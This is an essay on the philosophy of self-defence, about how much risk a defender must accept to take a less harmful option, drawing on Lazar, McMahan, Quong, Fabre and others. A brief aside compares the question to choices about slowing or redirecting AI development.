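# How much a defender must give up for a less harmful option, and what follows for AI development

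## Why necessity depends on what the alternative costs

Self-defence is the use of force to stop someone from harming oneself. Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that a person may injure or even kill an attacker in self-defence, and most legal systems agree. Philosophers ask what explains this permission and where it ends. One limit is necessity, which means that a defender may not inflict a harm if a less harmful option would do. But it is unclear what "would do" means, because the less harmful option is often worse for the defender.

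Suppose a woman is trying to murder a man out of jealousy. He can kill her, which gives him a 0.9 chance of surviving, or he can try to stop her by breaking her arm. If breaking her arm also gave him a 0.9 chance, killing her would plainly be wrong. If it gave him only a 0.1 chance, most people would let him kill her. *Self-Defense* (2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that these numbers come from, also includes a version in which breaking her arm gives him a 0.7 chance, and tentatively suggests that he must then break her arm. That would mean accepting a 0.3 chance of being murdered instead of 0.1 so that the person trying to murder him can live. The required sacrifice is the most that a defender must give up to take a less harmful option. Philosophers disagree about how large it is and which losses count towards it.

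Philosophers generally agree on four conditions for justified self-defense, which Lazar (2012) sets out in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. The defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some ground for preferring his interests to those of the person he harms, and the force must be both proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it. A robber whose victim fights back fails the first condition because the threat he faces is justified. Some philosophers require only that the threat contravene the defender's rights, even if the attacker has a good overall reason for posing it. When Lazar wrote, there was a large literature on the first three conditions but very little on necessity.

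### Liability and the lesser evil

The attacker's liability usually satisfies the second condition. A person is liable to a harm when she has lost, or lacks, the usual right against it. The standard example is a would-be murderer. If the defender has to kill her to survive, he does not wrong her or owe her compensation, and she may not fight back. Some philosophers think she forfeits her right by attacking, while others think the right never covered such a situation.

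Philosophers disagree more sharply about what makes a person liable. Suppose a careful driver's well-kept car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, and the wind blows a man down a well, on top of someone trapped at the bottom. If only blameworthy people are liable, neither the driver nor the falling man is. Jeff McMahan holds that responsibility is enough, so the driver is liable because she chose an activity she knew to be risky. The falling man chose nothing, so he is not liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson counted both as liable because each will violate the victim's right unless the victim stops them. Jonathan Quong and others think a defender may sometimes give his own life extra weight even against a person who is not liable. All of these views allow lethal defence against the jealous murderer when nothing milder is available, so her case is a good one for testing necessity without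 first settling the theory of liability.

A lesser-evil justification works differently. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one workman. If she may do so, the workman still has his right not to be killed, but the much greater harm to the five overrides it. Steinhoff (2015) gives a milder example in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*. A man has a heart attack outside a closed pharmacy, and Pauline smashes the window to get the drug that will save him. She is fully justified, but she still owes the owner for the window. A defender owes a liable attacker no such compensation. McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, likewise distinguishes a killing that wrongs its victim but averts a disaster from a killing that wrongs nobody.

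The two justifications also permit very different amounts of harm. A defender may harm a liable attacker more than the attacker threatens to harm him, and many people think that an innocent victim may kill several murderous attackers to save his own life. A lesser-evil justification requires the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm done. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, guesses at the ratio from the trolley case. He suggests that philosophers have kept the number of people on the main track at five because fewer people would accept turning the trolley to save four or three. He acknowledges that this is speculation about common intuitions, but if it is right, the rough ratio would be five lives saved for each bystander killed as a side effect.

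Steinhoff argues that a defender can be unjustified in harming an attacker even when the attacker is liable to that harm. Suppose that Bill, who hates Jill, shoots her in the arm. Unknown to Bill, Jill was about to murder somebody, and only that shot could save the victim. Steinhoff says that Jill was liable to the shot but that Bill was still not justified in firing it. Other philosophers hold that a person can be liable only to harm that is necessary. Both sides agree that killing an attacker is wrong when a less harmful option would work just as well and require no sacrifice from the defender, but they disagree about whether it wrongs the attacker herself.

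### Two different comparisons

Proportionality and necessity are easy to confuse because both involve weighing harm inflicted against harm averted, but they differ in what the defensive act is compared with.

For proportionality the comparison is with doing nothing. Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria's only defence is a flamethrower that would kill her. Victoria has no milder means, so the wrong in using the flamethrower cannot lie in her passing one over. Death is simply too much to inflict in order to avoid a slap. McMahan is explicit that other means of defence have no bearing on this judgement. (He and others then divide it in two. Narrow proportionality limits what a defender may do to a liable person, and wide proportionality, which is stricter, limits what he may do to everyone else.)

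Necessity, unlike proportionality, depends on the defender's other options. Killing the jealous murderer is proportionate whether or not the defender could have broken her arm instead, because she is culpably trying to kill him. But whether killing her is necessary depends entirely on what breaking her arm would have involved.

Lazar gives a contrived but useful case in which defensive harm is necessary but disproportionate. An attacker is about to break the defender's wrist. The defender's foot is on a pressure pad, and he has only two options. If he keeps it there, a dart will kill the attacker; if he lifts it, a different dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test, because the only alternative is worse for her and protects him no better, but it fails the proportionality test, because a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist,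 even though he has no harmless option. Lazar concludes that the defender should lift his foot as the lesser wrong, but that doing so is not justified self-defence.

Cases like that are rare. Normally a defender can at least submit, and then the two tests apply in sequence. Proportionality leaves the options that would each be acceptable if the others did not exist, and necessity is then used to choose among them. A killing can therefore be easily proportionate but still unnecessary. Suppose the murderer's victim has a 0.9 chance of surviving if he kills her and a 0.7 chance if he breaks her arm. To judge whether killing her is proportionate, he weighs her death against his 0.9 chance of survival. To judge whether it is necessary, he weighs the difference between her death and a broken arm against the additional 0.2 chance.

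### The least-harm rule and what it leaves out

Put simply, necessity requires a defender to use the least harmful means that works. Lazar calls this the pretheoretical view and also finds it in law, for instance in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. Steinhoff doubts that courts apply the formula literally and thinks it would be morally implausible if they did. The formula is fine as a first approximation. A defender must choose the option that hurts the attacker less if both options are equally sure to save him, require the same sacrifice from him, and affect nobody else, but any of these conditions can fail.

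The choice between defensive options depends partly on who would suffer the harm. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan imagines a victim who can stop a would-be killer either by breaking his arm or by a method that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. Although the broken finger is the smaller harm, she ought to break the arm, because the attacker is liable and the bystander is not. The usual way to account for this is to compare morally weighted harm, which is harm multiplied by how much it matters morally. A liable attacker's injuries get a lower multiplier, or target weight (w), than a bystander's or the defender's own.

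In the encyclopedia's ledge case, a victim can save his life by pushing a culpable attacker off a ledge, which breaks the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which breaks his own arm. Intuitively, he may push. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broken leg is a harm of 12 and the broken arm a harm of 10. Pushing then does less weighted harm whenever w, the weight on the attacker's harm, is below 10/12, or about 0.83. If the victim would instead land with only a bruise, a harm of 1, w would have to be below 1/12 to favour pushing. The threshold drops because jumping now harms the victim less, while the attacker's injury and guilt are the same in both versions.

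Options also differ in how likely they are to succeed, which makes "means that works" too vague to be useful. In one of Lazar's examples, the defender can shoot the attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, with a 0.5 chance. If a means "works" whenever it has some chance of success, he has to disarm her. He would have to do so even if the chance were only 0.1, so his own prospects would count for almost nothing. In McMahan's example, soldiers can save 100 civilians for certain but kill one innocent bystander, or take an 80 per cent chance of saving them and kill no one. If the second plan saves either everyone or no one, its expected loss is 20 lives, and McMahan concludes that the more harmful plan does no unnecessary harm.

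Comparing an option only with alternatives that are at least as likely to succeed fixes this problem but permits too much harm, because any advantage in likelihood, however small, can justify the more harmful option. McMahan describes this rule as the traditional understanding of necessity. Under it, if disarming the attacker has a 0.85 chance of success, the defender may kill her rather than break her rib to gain five percentage points in the chance of success. In McMahan's counterexample, soldiers can either kill ten culpable enemies, with a 99 per cent chance of saving 100 civilians, or save the civilians for certain in a way that harms no enemy but kills two bystanders. The traditional rule favours the second plan because it is surer, even though it kills two innocent people to avoid an expected loss of one life. Loosening "at least as likely" to "similarly likely" does not help much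 because, as Lazar points out, the same kind of counterexample arises wherever one sets the threshold.

A less harmful defense can leave the defender worse off even when it gives her the same chance of survival. Lazar's defender might successfully disarm the attacker but end up with a broken arm. McMahan gives two cases. In the first, the victim can kill a would-be murderer and escape unharmed, or incapacitate him without harming him and suffer a painful bruise from his attempt. She must accept the bruise, because nobody may kill even someone this culpable merely to avoid a bruise. In the second, he breaks both her legs if she incapacitates him instead of killing him. McMahan treats the broken legs as what will happen by default and asks whether killing him would be a proportionate way to prevent that. If it would be, killing him is necessary, although she would have survived without it.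 She may still spare him and bear the injury, so a necessary harm need not be the only permissible choice.

If McMahan's condition holds, the sacrifice a defender must make to use a less harmful option against a murderer lies somewhere between a bruise and two broken legs. The least-harm rule cannot narrow this wide range because it ignores what the defender must give up. Lazar would replace it with a test of whether the harsher option reduces the risk to the people under threat enough to justify its extra harm.

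All these comparisons depend on what the defender can know. Suppose he shoots and kills an attacker, with no way of knowing that a button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier. The killing was unnecessary given all the facts, but necessary given the evidence a reasonable person in his position would have had. Lazar argues for the second standard because the first would rule out nearly all lethal defence. There is almost always some perfectly placed shot that would disable an attacker without killing her, if the defender knew where to aim. By the same standard, a defender who throws a grenade beside a bystander when a single rifle shot would have been enough fails the test, even if the bystander happens to escape unhurt. A 0.7 chance of survival is therefore the chance that a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would assign, and the defender cannot be blamed for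 passing over an option he could not reasonably have known about.

AI developers and governments face a similar choice, though most of the people it puts at risk are not attackers. The kind of slowdown described in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) would leave today's models in use and hold back stronger ones. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, favours the narrower course of shifting computing power from self-improving AI to curing disease. If slower or narrower development is safer but brings fewer or later benefits, when does the riskier course still count as necessary?

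## Trading the defender's risk against the attacker's harm

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar starts from the least-harm rule and changes it in four steps. He counts harm to everyone, gives each person's harm a moral weight, replaces harm with the risk of harm, and drops the assumption that all options protect the defender equally well. The last step matters most here because it makes necessity depend on how much more risk the defender must accept to spare the attacker a given harm.

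### Whose harm counts, and how much

Suppose a defender can stop a would-be killer by shooting her in the arm or the leg. Both wounds would be equally bad for her, but the shot at her leg might also hit a bystander. He should clearly aim at her arm, and a rule that covers only harm to the attacker cannot explain why. Lazar argues that we can't explain it by calling the risk to the bystander disproportionate either. Suppose the defender is also protecting nine other people. Saving ten lives might well justify a risk to one bystander, so the shot at the leg could be proportionate. It would still be wrong, because the shot at the arm would save the same ten people without endangering anyone else.

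When bystanders may also be harmed, the defender has to weight the harms, as in the case of the bystander's broken finger. Suppose aiming at the attacker's arm does her 12 units of harm, while aiming at her leg does her 8 and the bystander an expected 3. Aiming at the leg does less total harm, 11 against 12. But if the attacker's harm has a target weight of 0.2 and the bystander's has a weight of 1, the weighted harm is 2.4 for the arm and 4.6 for the leg, so the defender should aim at the arm.

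The third step concerns what the defender can foresee. Suppose he shoots his attacker in the leg, and the bullet cuts an artery and kills her. By a fluke, a shot to the head would have lodged safely in her skull. He chose the option that risked less harm, so Lazar counts the killing as necessary. The rule still needs the standard of reasonable evidence to handle the case of the hidden button under the desk, because pressing the button would have been less risky than shooting.

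### Three thresholds that fail

Even after these changes, the defender would have to disarm his attacker for a 0.5 chance of survival instead of shooting her for a 0.9 chance, because disarming her could avert the threat. The simplest repair is to compare only options with a sufficiently high chance of success, but this requires specifying how high. If the threshold is 0.5, disarming qualifies and the defender must still accept a chance of survival that is 0.4 lower. If it is 0.6, disarming doesn't qualify and he may kill her, though he would have had to disarm her if the chance had been 0.61. It is hard to believe that her life should depend on the difference between 0.59 and 0.61. Lazar allows that an arbitrary threshold might be a useful heuristic, but he wants one that can be justified.

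He looks for the reason in proportionality. On this view, the defender may first maximise his chance of survival, as long as the harm stays proportionate, and then compare only the options that give him an equal or better chance. This gives the traditional rule a rationale, but it still lets him kill the attacker to raise his chance from 0.85 to 0.9 when he could disarm her instead. Lazar adds a case in which the attacker threatens two people and will use a bystander as a human shield if the defender shoots. Saving two lives may make the risk to the bystander proportionate. The view would then permit shooting however small its advantage over disarming, although the defender should arguably accept some extra risk to spare the bystander.

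Changing "equal or better" to "similar or better" only shifts the boundary. If "similar" means within 0.1, the defender must disarm his attacker when disarming has a 0.85 chance of working, but may kill her when the chance is 0.79. The change also makes differences in his chances irrelevant within the boundary. If a method that works 81 per cent of the time would spare his attacker a sprained wrist, he would have to use it instead of one that works 90 per cent of the time, nearly doubling his risk of being murdered.

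The law of war contains a threshold of this kind. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacking force to choose the one that endangers civilians least. In Lazar's example, a commander has to kill twenty elite enemy fighters hiding in an apartment block with fifty civilians. Artillery is much more likely to succeed but will probably kill many of the civilians. Snipers would put no civilians at risk but would probably let a few fighters escape. If those escapes are enough to make the two military advantages dissimilar, the article permits the artillery, provided it is proportionate, no matter how many more civilians it kills. Lazar thinks the artillery should be ruled out because the snipers offer a definite military advantage, even though it is smaller.

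### Extra harm for extra protection

Each threshold gives one consideration strict priority over the other, up to a point. Lazar concludes that the defender has to weigh both at once. Under his final rule, a harmful option is necessary only if, compared with each less harmful alternative, it reduces the risk to the people under threat by enough to justify the extra risk of morally weighted harm.

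Lazar illustrates this by describing each option with two numbers, the weighted harm it inflicts and the weighted harm it averts. First the defender chooses between [10, 10] and [11, 10]. The second option inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more, so it is unnecessary even on the least-harm rule. Then the defender chooses between [10, 10] and [15, 14]. The harsher option protects him better, but it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more. Lazar rejects it because one of those five units is superfluous, but he would have accepted it at [15, 15].

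These figures show how the subtraction works, but they do not separate necessity from proportionality. An option that inflicts 15 to avert 14 does more weighted harm than it prevents, so it is already disproportionate, and so is one that inflicts 11 to avert 10. Adding ten to the harm averted in each option separates the two requirements. Between [10, 20] and [15, 24], either option would be proportionate if it were the only one available, but the harsher one is unnecessary because its five extra units of harm avert only four more. The requirements are still linked when the defender is able to do nothing, because doing nothing is then one of the less harmful alternatives in the comparison, so any harm that passes Lazar's test must also be proportionate.

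Other philosophers have arrived at much the same idea. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) applies it to the requirement that war be a last resort. Diplomacy often cannot achieve everything a war would, and if it fails, an aggressor may have used the time to strengthen its army. A government must therefore decide whether war's additional benefits justify its additional harms. McMahan independently of Lazar developed what he calls the trade-off interpretation of necessity. He first presented the trade-off as a separate principle to be added to the traditional requirement, but later called that a mistake.

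### The required sacrifice in symbols

Because Lazar's numbers already include the moral weights, they do not show how heavily he discounts the attacker's harm. It helps to write the weight separately, in notation that is this reference's and not his. Let H be the extra harm that the harsher option does to the target, and let C be the extra expected cost to the defender of taking the milder option. The harsher option passes if

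w × H ≤ C

The defender must therefore take the milder option if the harm it brings him, C, is less than w × H, where w is the weight given to harm to the target and H is the harm that the milder option spares the target. Harm to the defender himself has a weight of 1. C includes injuries as well as the risk of death, because Lazar counts incidental harm to the defender on the same side as the harm averted.

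Suppose that death is a harm of 100, a broken rib is a harm of 2 and w is 0.2. If shooting the attacker would kill her and disarming her would only break a rib, disarming spares her a harm of 98. The defender must therefore accept up to 0.2 × 98, or 19.6, in expected harm to himself. If disarming has a 0.85 chance of saving him and shooting has a 0.9 chance, disarming adds 0.05 to his risk of death. That is an expected harm of 5, so he must disarm her. If disarming has only a 0.5 chance, the added risk is 0.4 and the expected harm is 40, so he may shoot. With these numbers, he must disarm her whenever doing so gives him a better than 0.704 chance of survival.

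The defender's injuries count toward the same total. If disarming her carries the same risk of death for him as shooting but breaks his arm, a harm of 10, he has to accept the broken arm. If disarming her breaks his arm and also adds 0.15 to his risk of death, the combined harm to him exceeds 19.6 and he may shoot.

The example assumes the attacker will certainly die if the defender shoots. If she dies only when the shot saves him, her expected harm is 90 instead of 100, and the sacrifice required of him falls to a little under 18. He must still disarm her in the 0.85 case and may still shoot her in the 0.5 case.

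### When several options pass

The rule does not always pick a single option. In another of Lazar's examples, the defender can shoot the attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her by breaking her arm, or do nothing and die. Shooting is the most likely to save him, and beheading and disarming are less likely to than shooting but as likely as each other. The table adds invented probabilities to the example and uses w = 0.2 and a harm of 10 for a broken arm.

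| Option | Chance of survival | Weighted harm to attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | No harm to justify |
| Disarm | 0.5 | 2 | Passes |
| Behead | 0.5 | 20 | Fails, because disarming is as safe and does 18 less harm |
| Shoot | 0.9 | 20 | Passes, because 18 more harm than disarming averts 40 |

If the defender could not disarm the attacker, the rule would also permit beheading. Beheading is less likely to work than shooting, but the rule compares an option only with less harmful ones, and shooting is no less harmful to the attacker.

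The same feature explains why a defender may sacrifice more than the rule requires. Shooting does more harm than disarming, so the option to shoot never counts against disarming. The defender in this example is required to sacrifice 18, but he may still disarm the attacker at a sacrifice of 40. Lazar mentions a defender who is especially reluctant to harm his attacker. McMahan leaves the same choice to the victim who faces two broken legs, but he suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her could not make it for her, at least if killing the murderer would be no worse for the third party than sparing him. If he is right, people may exceed the required sacrifice only when the losses are their own.

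Hurka allows less freedom, since he permits a war only if its balance of benefits over harms is better than that of any alternative. By that standard, shooting in the table scores 70 (90 minus 20) and disarming scores 48 (50 minus 2). Disarming would then be wrong, even though it is the merciful choice and only the defender gives anything up by choosing it. The standard makes more sense for war, where a government that accepts a worse outcome accepts it mostly for other people.

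McMahan points out that when options are compared in pairs, A might be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because a factor may matter in one comparison but not in the others. A defender who compared his options this way could then eliminate the wrong one. The formula cannot produce such inconsistent rankings, since it gives every option a single score, the harm averted minus w times the harm inflicted. But this consistency depends on assuming a fixed weight and a common scale, so it does not answer McMahan's worry.

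It can also be unclear which alternatives are available when other people could act. *Necessity and Other-Defence* describes a case in which X can stop an attack by inflicting 5 or 10 units of harm, and Y can stop it by inflicting 3 or 4. If each has to consider only her own options, X may inflict 5. The paper argues that no more than 3 is permissible, because the requirement is meant to spare the attacker needless harm, whoever inflicts it. It also adds a rescuer to the case of the careful driver whose car goes out of control. The rescuer can and will puncture the car's tyres, injuring the driver slightly, so the pedestrian may not blow up the car.

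Lazar's rule can give the same result, since a pedestrian who knows that help is coming can survive by doing nothing. When help is uncertain, waiting for it is another risky option. If the rescuer had a 0.9 chance of succeeding and a grenade was certain to work, the pedestrian's expected loss from waiting would be 10. Waiting would spare the driver's life, so even at w = 0.2 the required sacrifice would be close to 20 and the pedestrian would have to wait. A driver who meant no harm presumably has a higher w than a murderer, which makes the demand stronger. *Necessity and Other-Defence* is more lenient and allows a victim to defend himself if he cannot know that help will come.

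Lazar applies the rule to groups as well. Suppose three people each face a different attacker, and each, acting alone, can survive only by killing. Together they could overpower all three attackers without killing anyone. If each reasonably expects the others to act alone, each killing may be necessary for the person who does it, but the three have still done unnecessary harm as a group. Lazar holds armies to the group standard because their members act together and can coordinate.

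### The missing weight

The formula shows how to make the trade but gives no value for w, and the value can reverse the verdict. Using the same harms for death and a broken rib:

| w | Required sacrifice | If disarming costs 5 | If disarming costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9 | May shoot | May shoot |
| 0.2 | 19.6 | Must disarm | May shoot |
| 0.5 | 49 | Must disarm | Must disarm |

Judgements about particular cases narrow the range somewhat. Lazar finds it implausible that a defender may kill to raise his chance of surviving by 0.05. If he is right, w must be above about 0.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively suggests that a man with a 0.7 chance of surviving if he breaks the jealous murderer's arm may not kill her for a 0.9 chance. Breaking her arm instead of killing her adds 20 to his expected harm and spares her 90, so w must be above 0.22. McMahan's case of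 the broken legs sets an upper limit. If two broken legs are a harm of 24, and the victim may kill to prevent them, w can be no higher than 0.24.

These judgements are barely consistent, and only because of a guess about how bad two broken legs are. If the harm is 20 instead of 24, the upper limit falls to 0.2 and no value of w fits all three cases. So we can't infer w from intuitions without already knowing how injuries compare with risks of death, and there is no agreed scale for that. Hurka lists harder comparisons, such as soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives or economic costs against deterrence, and accepts that people who agree on all the facts may still weigh them differently. But he thinks some cases are clear. Preventing the Rwandan genocide by force, for example, would have been proportionate on any reasonable weighting. A common scale matters less when one side is much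 larger than the other, as with a death against a bruise, but most of the cases that decide how much a defender must give up are closer than that.

Using a single weight also connects judgements that look separate. Many people think an innocent person may kill a large number of murderous attackers to save his life. If the attackers' harms add up, killing twenty of them to guarantee his survival inflicts a weighted harm of 2,000 × w to avert a harm of 100, which is permissible only if w is 0.05 or less. But a weight that low also permits him to kill a single attacker, instead of breaking her rib, to gain a 0.05 chance of survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Frances Kamm's view that one should compare the wrong with what has to be done to each wrongdoer separately. This avoids the problem because the attackers' harms never add up, but it also removes any limit on how many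 attackers a person may kill, which many philosophers find unacceptable.

The weight should also depend on the defender's confidence. Lazar argues that an attacker's harm counts for more if there is a real chance that she is not liable, and that averting the threat matters less if the threat might be justified. Lazar does not calculate the first effect, but averaging gives an easy estimate. Suppose a defender is 70 per cent sure that he faces a murderer, with w = 0.2, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she is innocent, in which case her harm counts in full. The average weight is 0.44 and the required sacrifice is about 43. He must now disarm her even if that leaves him with a 0.5 chance instead of 0.9. Lazar thinks such doubts are unusual when someone attacks without provocation in ordinary life but normal in war, and concludes that soldiers could seldom meet the standard that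 applies to individuals.

In a reply to Steinhoff about the decision to go to war, Uniacke objects to merging necessity with a comparison of values. Suppose a passer-by finds children suffering from the heat in a locked car. She can smash the window with somebody's valuable antique war club, or try a screwdriver that may not break toughened glass. Uniacke argues that deciding whether she needs the club mainly means predicting what would happen if she tried the screwdriver, and that whether the children's safety is worth damaging the club is a separate question about proportionality.

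In that example prediction settles the matter, because hardly anyone would put children at risk to protect a club. It settles much less when the choice is between a 0.7 and a 0.9 chance of survival, because the defender may know both figures exactly and still not know whether he has to accept the lower chance. Uniacke accepts that judgements of necessity sometimes include judging how much risk and loss is acceptable. The formula still separates prediction from evaluation, since the probabilities come from predictions and w is a moral judgement.

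Lazar recognises that people may set the weights to suit themselves if the trade has no fixed structure. He replies that philosophers should give considered arguments for particular weights, because an artificial rule just assumes one view of the relative value of risk and harm and imposes it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a threshold is correct in principle, but it is less convincing as advice on regulating people who are frightened or have an interest in the result. A threshold of 0.1 is arbitrary, but an outsider can check whether someone kept to it. Without a threshold, a defender who killed to reduce his own risk by 0.05 can always claim that his attacker's harm deserved a weight of only 0.05. Lazar's objections to the thresholds show that w, the weight given to the attacker's harm, is above zero, and self-defence would hardly be possible if that harm counted in full. Where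 w falls between those limits depends on what a victim still owes the person who is trying to kill him.

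## Why an attacker is owed any sacrifice

Suppose a defender can stop a man who is trying to kill her with either of two grenades. The large one would blow off both his arms and both his legs, and the small one only his left arm. In *Rescue and Necessity*, Joseph and Pummer (2023) take either injury to be proportionate to an attempted murder, but hold that she may not use the large grenade if she has both. Almost no one disputes this, but it is hard to explain why. The man has lost his usual right against being maimed in her defence, and he is using unnecessary violence himself. Steinhoff remarks that such a man is hardly in a position to complain about unnecessary force. He adds that we can't simply reply that attackers forfeit only their right against necessary harm, because that claim itself needs an argument.

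If both grenades are equally safe for the defender, it makes no practical difference why the attacker's other three limbs still count. It matters if using the small grenade would break her arm, because how much she must put up with to spare those limbs depends on why they count. Philosophers have given at least four explanations.

### Counting the attacker's harm for less

Lazar and McMahan hold that an attacker's injuries still count, but for less, because he is liable to them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this explains why the victim in the ledge case may break his attacker's leg instead of his own arm. But even a slight discount would explain that, so the case barely constrains w.

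Two of McMahan's cases set upper and lower limits on w. He thinks a victim should break a murderer's arm rather than a bystander's finger. But if she can either kill the murderer or incapacitate him harmlessly while giving the bystander a painful bruise, McMahan finds it clear that she ought to bruise the bystander. Suppose death is a harm of 100, a broken arm 10, a broken finger 3 and a bruise 1. Then the first case puts w below 0.3 and the second puts it above 0.01, so the required sacrifice for sparing a murderer's life could be anything from 1 to 30.

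The main objection is that discounting harm to the attacker restates the verdict without explaining why that harm still counts once he has lost his right, or why he would be the one with a complaint. McMahan's answer starts from the difference between liability and desert. On the usual view, a deserved harm is good in itself and may be inflicted even when it prevents nothing. Liability arises only when somebody has to suffer, and it determines who that should be. Harm to a liable person is therefore still regrettable, and there is no case for inflicting more of it than is unavoidable.

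This explains the two grenades well, but it helps less once the small grenade would break the defender's arm, because then somebody suffers whichever she picks. Justice presumably favours putting the harm on the man who caused the problem, but that does not tell us whether three of his limbs are too much to exchange for her arm. The value of w used in discounting must still come from somewhere else.

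### A claim to be rescued

Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong proposed a different reason in *Necessity, Moral Liability, and Defensive Harm* (2012). They argue that everyone has a humanitarian claim to protection from serious harm when others can provide it with a reasonably small sacrifice. A murderer loses his ordinary right not to be harmed in his victim's defence, but he keeps this claim.

Quong developed the idea in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020). Fabre sets out Quong's version before criticising it in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force* (2021). On Quong's account, a defensive harm is necessary if inflicting it is consistent with the duty of rescue that everyone, including the defender, owes the attacker. The attacker can't forfeit his claim to rescue because it places little burden on other people and is worth a great deal to him.

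If a prison catches fire, the guards must save the convicted murderers too, as long as this doesn't require an unreasonable sacrifice. If Albert falls into a lake while attacking Betty and is no longer a danger to her, she must pull him out on the same condition. Fabre agrees in both cases. Quong goes further and says that Betty fails in the same duty if she kills Albert during the attack when she could have avoided it with little sacrifice.

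The required sacrifice is then whatever a person must bear to rescue someone from serious harm. This has an advantage over discounting, because it does not require guessing w and philosophers have studied the duty to rescue separately. The limit does not fall when the person in danger is a murderer, since Quong, as Joseph and Pummer report, denies that wrongdoing reduces the sacrifice others must make to rescue the wrongdoer. But "modest" is vague. It certainly includes a bruise and excludes losing both legs, and most disputed cases lie in between.

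Fabre's conceptual objection is that not killing someone is different from rescuing him. If Betty shoots Albert when she could have left, it strains ordinary language to say that she failed to rescue him, because she killed him. Quong has two replies.

One reply compares two situations, which Joseph and Pummer adapt slightly. In the first, Betty can kill Albert or jump to safety at some sacrifice to herself. In the second, Albert will walk onto a faulty bridge and drown unless she makes the same sacrifice by jumping into an alcove, in which case he will give up and go home. If she doesn't jump, she kills Albert in the first situation but only lets him die in the second. Quong does not think she has to sacrifice more in the first, and Joseph and Pummer agree. If they are right, the distinction between killing and failing to rescue does not affect how much she must sacrifice, at least in this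 pair of situations.

His other reply is about a bodyguard who could redirect a runaway trolley from himself to his client. Quong thinks the bodyguard might have been allowed to do this to a stranger, but may not do it to a client he has agreed to protect, so a duty to protect someone can be the source of a duty not to harm him. Fabre answers that the contract creates two separate duties, one to give up more to protect the client and one to be more careful not to harm him. She compares the bodyguard to a parent, who does a greater wrong by hitting her own child than by hitting someone else's. The parent's decision to raise the child creates both duties, and the greater wrong is not a failure to rescue the child from herself. The comparison is persuasive, so the bodyguard example doesn't show that the duty not to harm comes from the duty to protect.

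Fabre also thinks the account contradicts itself. Albert has forfeited his right that Betty not kill him, but he keeps his right that she rescue him. Since rescuing him here just means not killing him, he both has and lacks a right that she not kill him.

This looks answerable. A man who sells his house loses the owner's right to keep the buyer out, but if the buyer promised not to move in until June, he still has a claim that she stay out until then. He had two grounds for keeping her out and has lost only one. Albert could likewise lose his general right against defensive harm but keep a narrower claim against harm that Betty can avoid with little sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Firth and Quong's attacker as forfeiting his rights only partially.

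Fabre notes, however, that Firth and Quong's wording covers both a claim to be rescued and a claim not to suffer avoidable harm, and that an opponent may ask why the attacker hasn't forfeited the second. The prison fire example doesn't settle this, because nobody in it is choosing how to fight off a prisoner. Another critique, *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm*, questions whether unnecessary harm can be defensive at all. The large grenade example is awkward for that objection, because the grenade would stop the attack even though a smaller one was available.

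### Does his guilt reduce what he can ask?

Another of Fabre's objections concerns the size of the sacrifice. Suppose Betty would be required to sacrifice C to pull Albert out of the lake. Now suppose he is still attacking, and she has two ways to kill him. In the first, he suffers harm H and she sacrifices C. The second is slightly more painful for him and slightly easier for her, so he suffers H + n and she sacrifices C − n. He is liable to H + n. Fabre takes Quong's view to imply that Betty must still choose the less painful method, because she would be required to sacrifice C at the lake. Fabre finds this hard to accept.

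Fabre supports her judgement with a case in which Albert, instead of attacking Betty, goes swimming in a stormy sea after she urged him not to, and is now drowning. One way of saving him requires Betty to sacrifice C and does him harm H. Another requires her to sacrifice C − n and does him harm H + n. If the first were the only way, she would have to use it. But Fabre's firm intuition is that Betty may choose the second, because Albert's own recklessness put him in danger. If recklessness makes that much difference, trying to murder Betty surely makes at least as much.

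Discounting Albert's harm gives Fabre the result she wants. Suppose that H is 100, C is 10 and n is 5. One way of killing Albert harms him by 100 and Betty by 10, and the other harms him by 105 and her by 5. The total is 110 either way, so any discount on Albert's harm allows Betty to choose the method that is easier on her.

Quong could reply that the example doesn't count against his account. The duty of rescue covers serious harm, and the extra pain Albert would suffer is not serious, so the duty may never have required Betty to give up anything to spare him. That seems right about this example, but it doesn't answer the case of the reckless swimmer. If people who cause their own danger can ask for less, then a murderer can ask for less than the prisoner in the fire, and the ordinary standard of rescue sets only the maximum a defender must give up. Fabre thinks Quong could accept this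 as a general point. If he did, he would need to say how far guilt lowers the standard, and his answer would be a weight much like w.

Joseph and Pummer argue that the rescue account sometimes requires too little of a defender. In one case, Albert is trying to cut off Betty's arm, and an unrelated runaway trolley is about to cut off her legs. One button stops Albert by severing his finger but leaves her in the trolley's path. A second button stops him by severing his arm and separately moves her out of the way. Losing both legs is far more than anyone must bear to save a stranger's arm, so the rescue account lets her press the second button. Joseph and Pummer think she may not, because she would be maiming Albert to escape a threat for which he is not responsible.

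The simple form of discounting has the same problem, because at w = 0.2 Betty's legs easily outweigh Albert's arm. But this is easy to fix by discounting harm to Albert only insofar as it prevents the injury he is threatening, and counting the harm he suffers because of the trolley in full or more. Joseph and Pummer suggest that Quong could amend his view similarly, but he would have to give up the idea that the duty not to inflict unnecessary harm simply is a duty of rescue.

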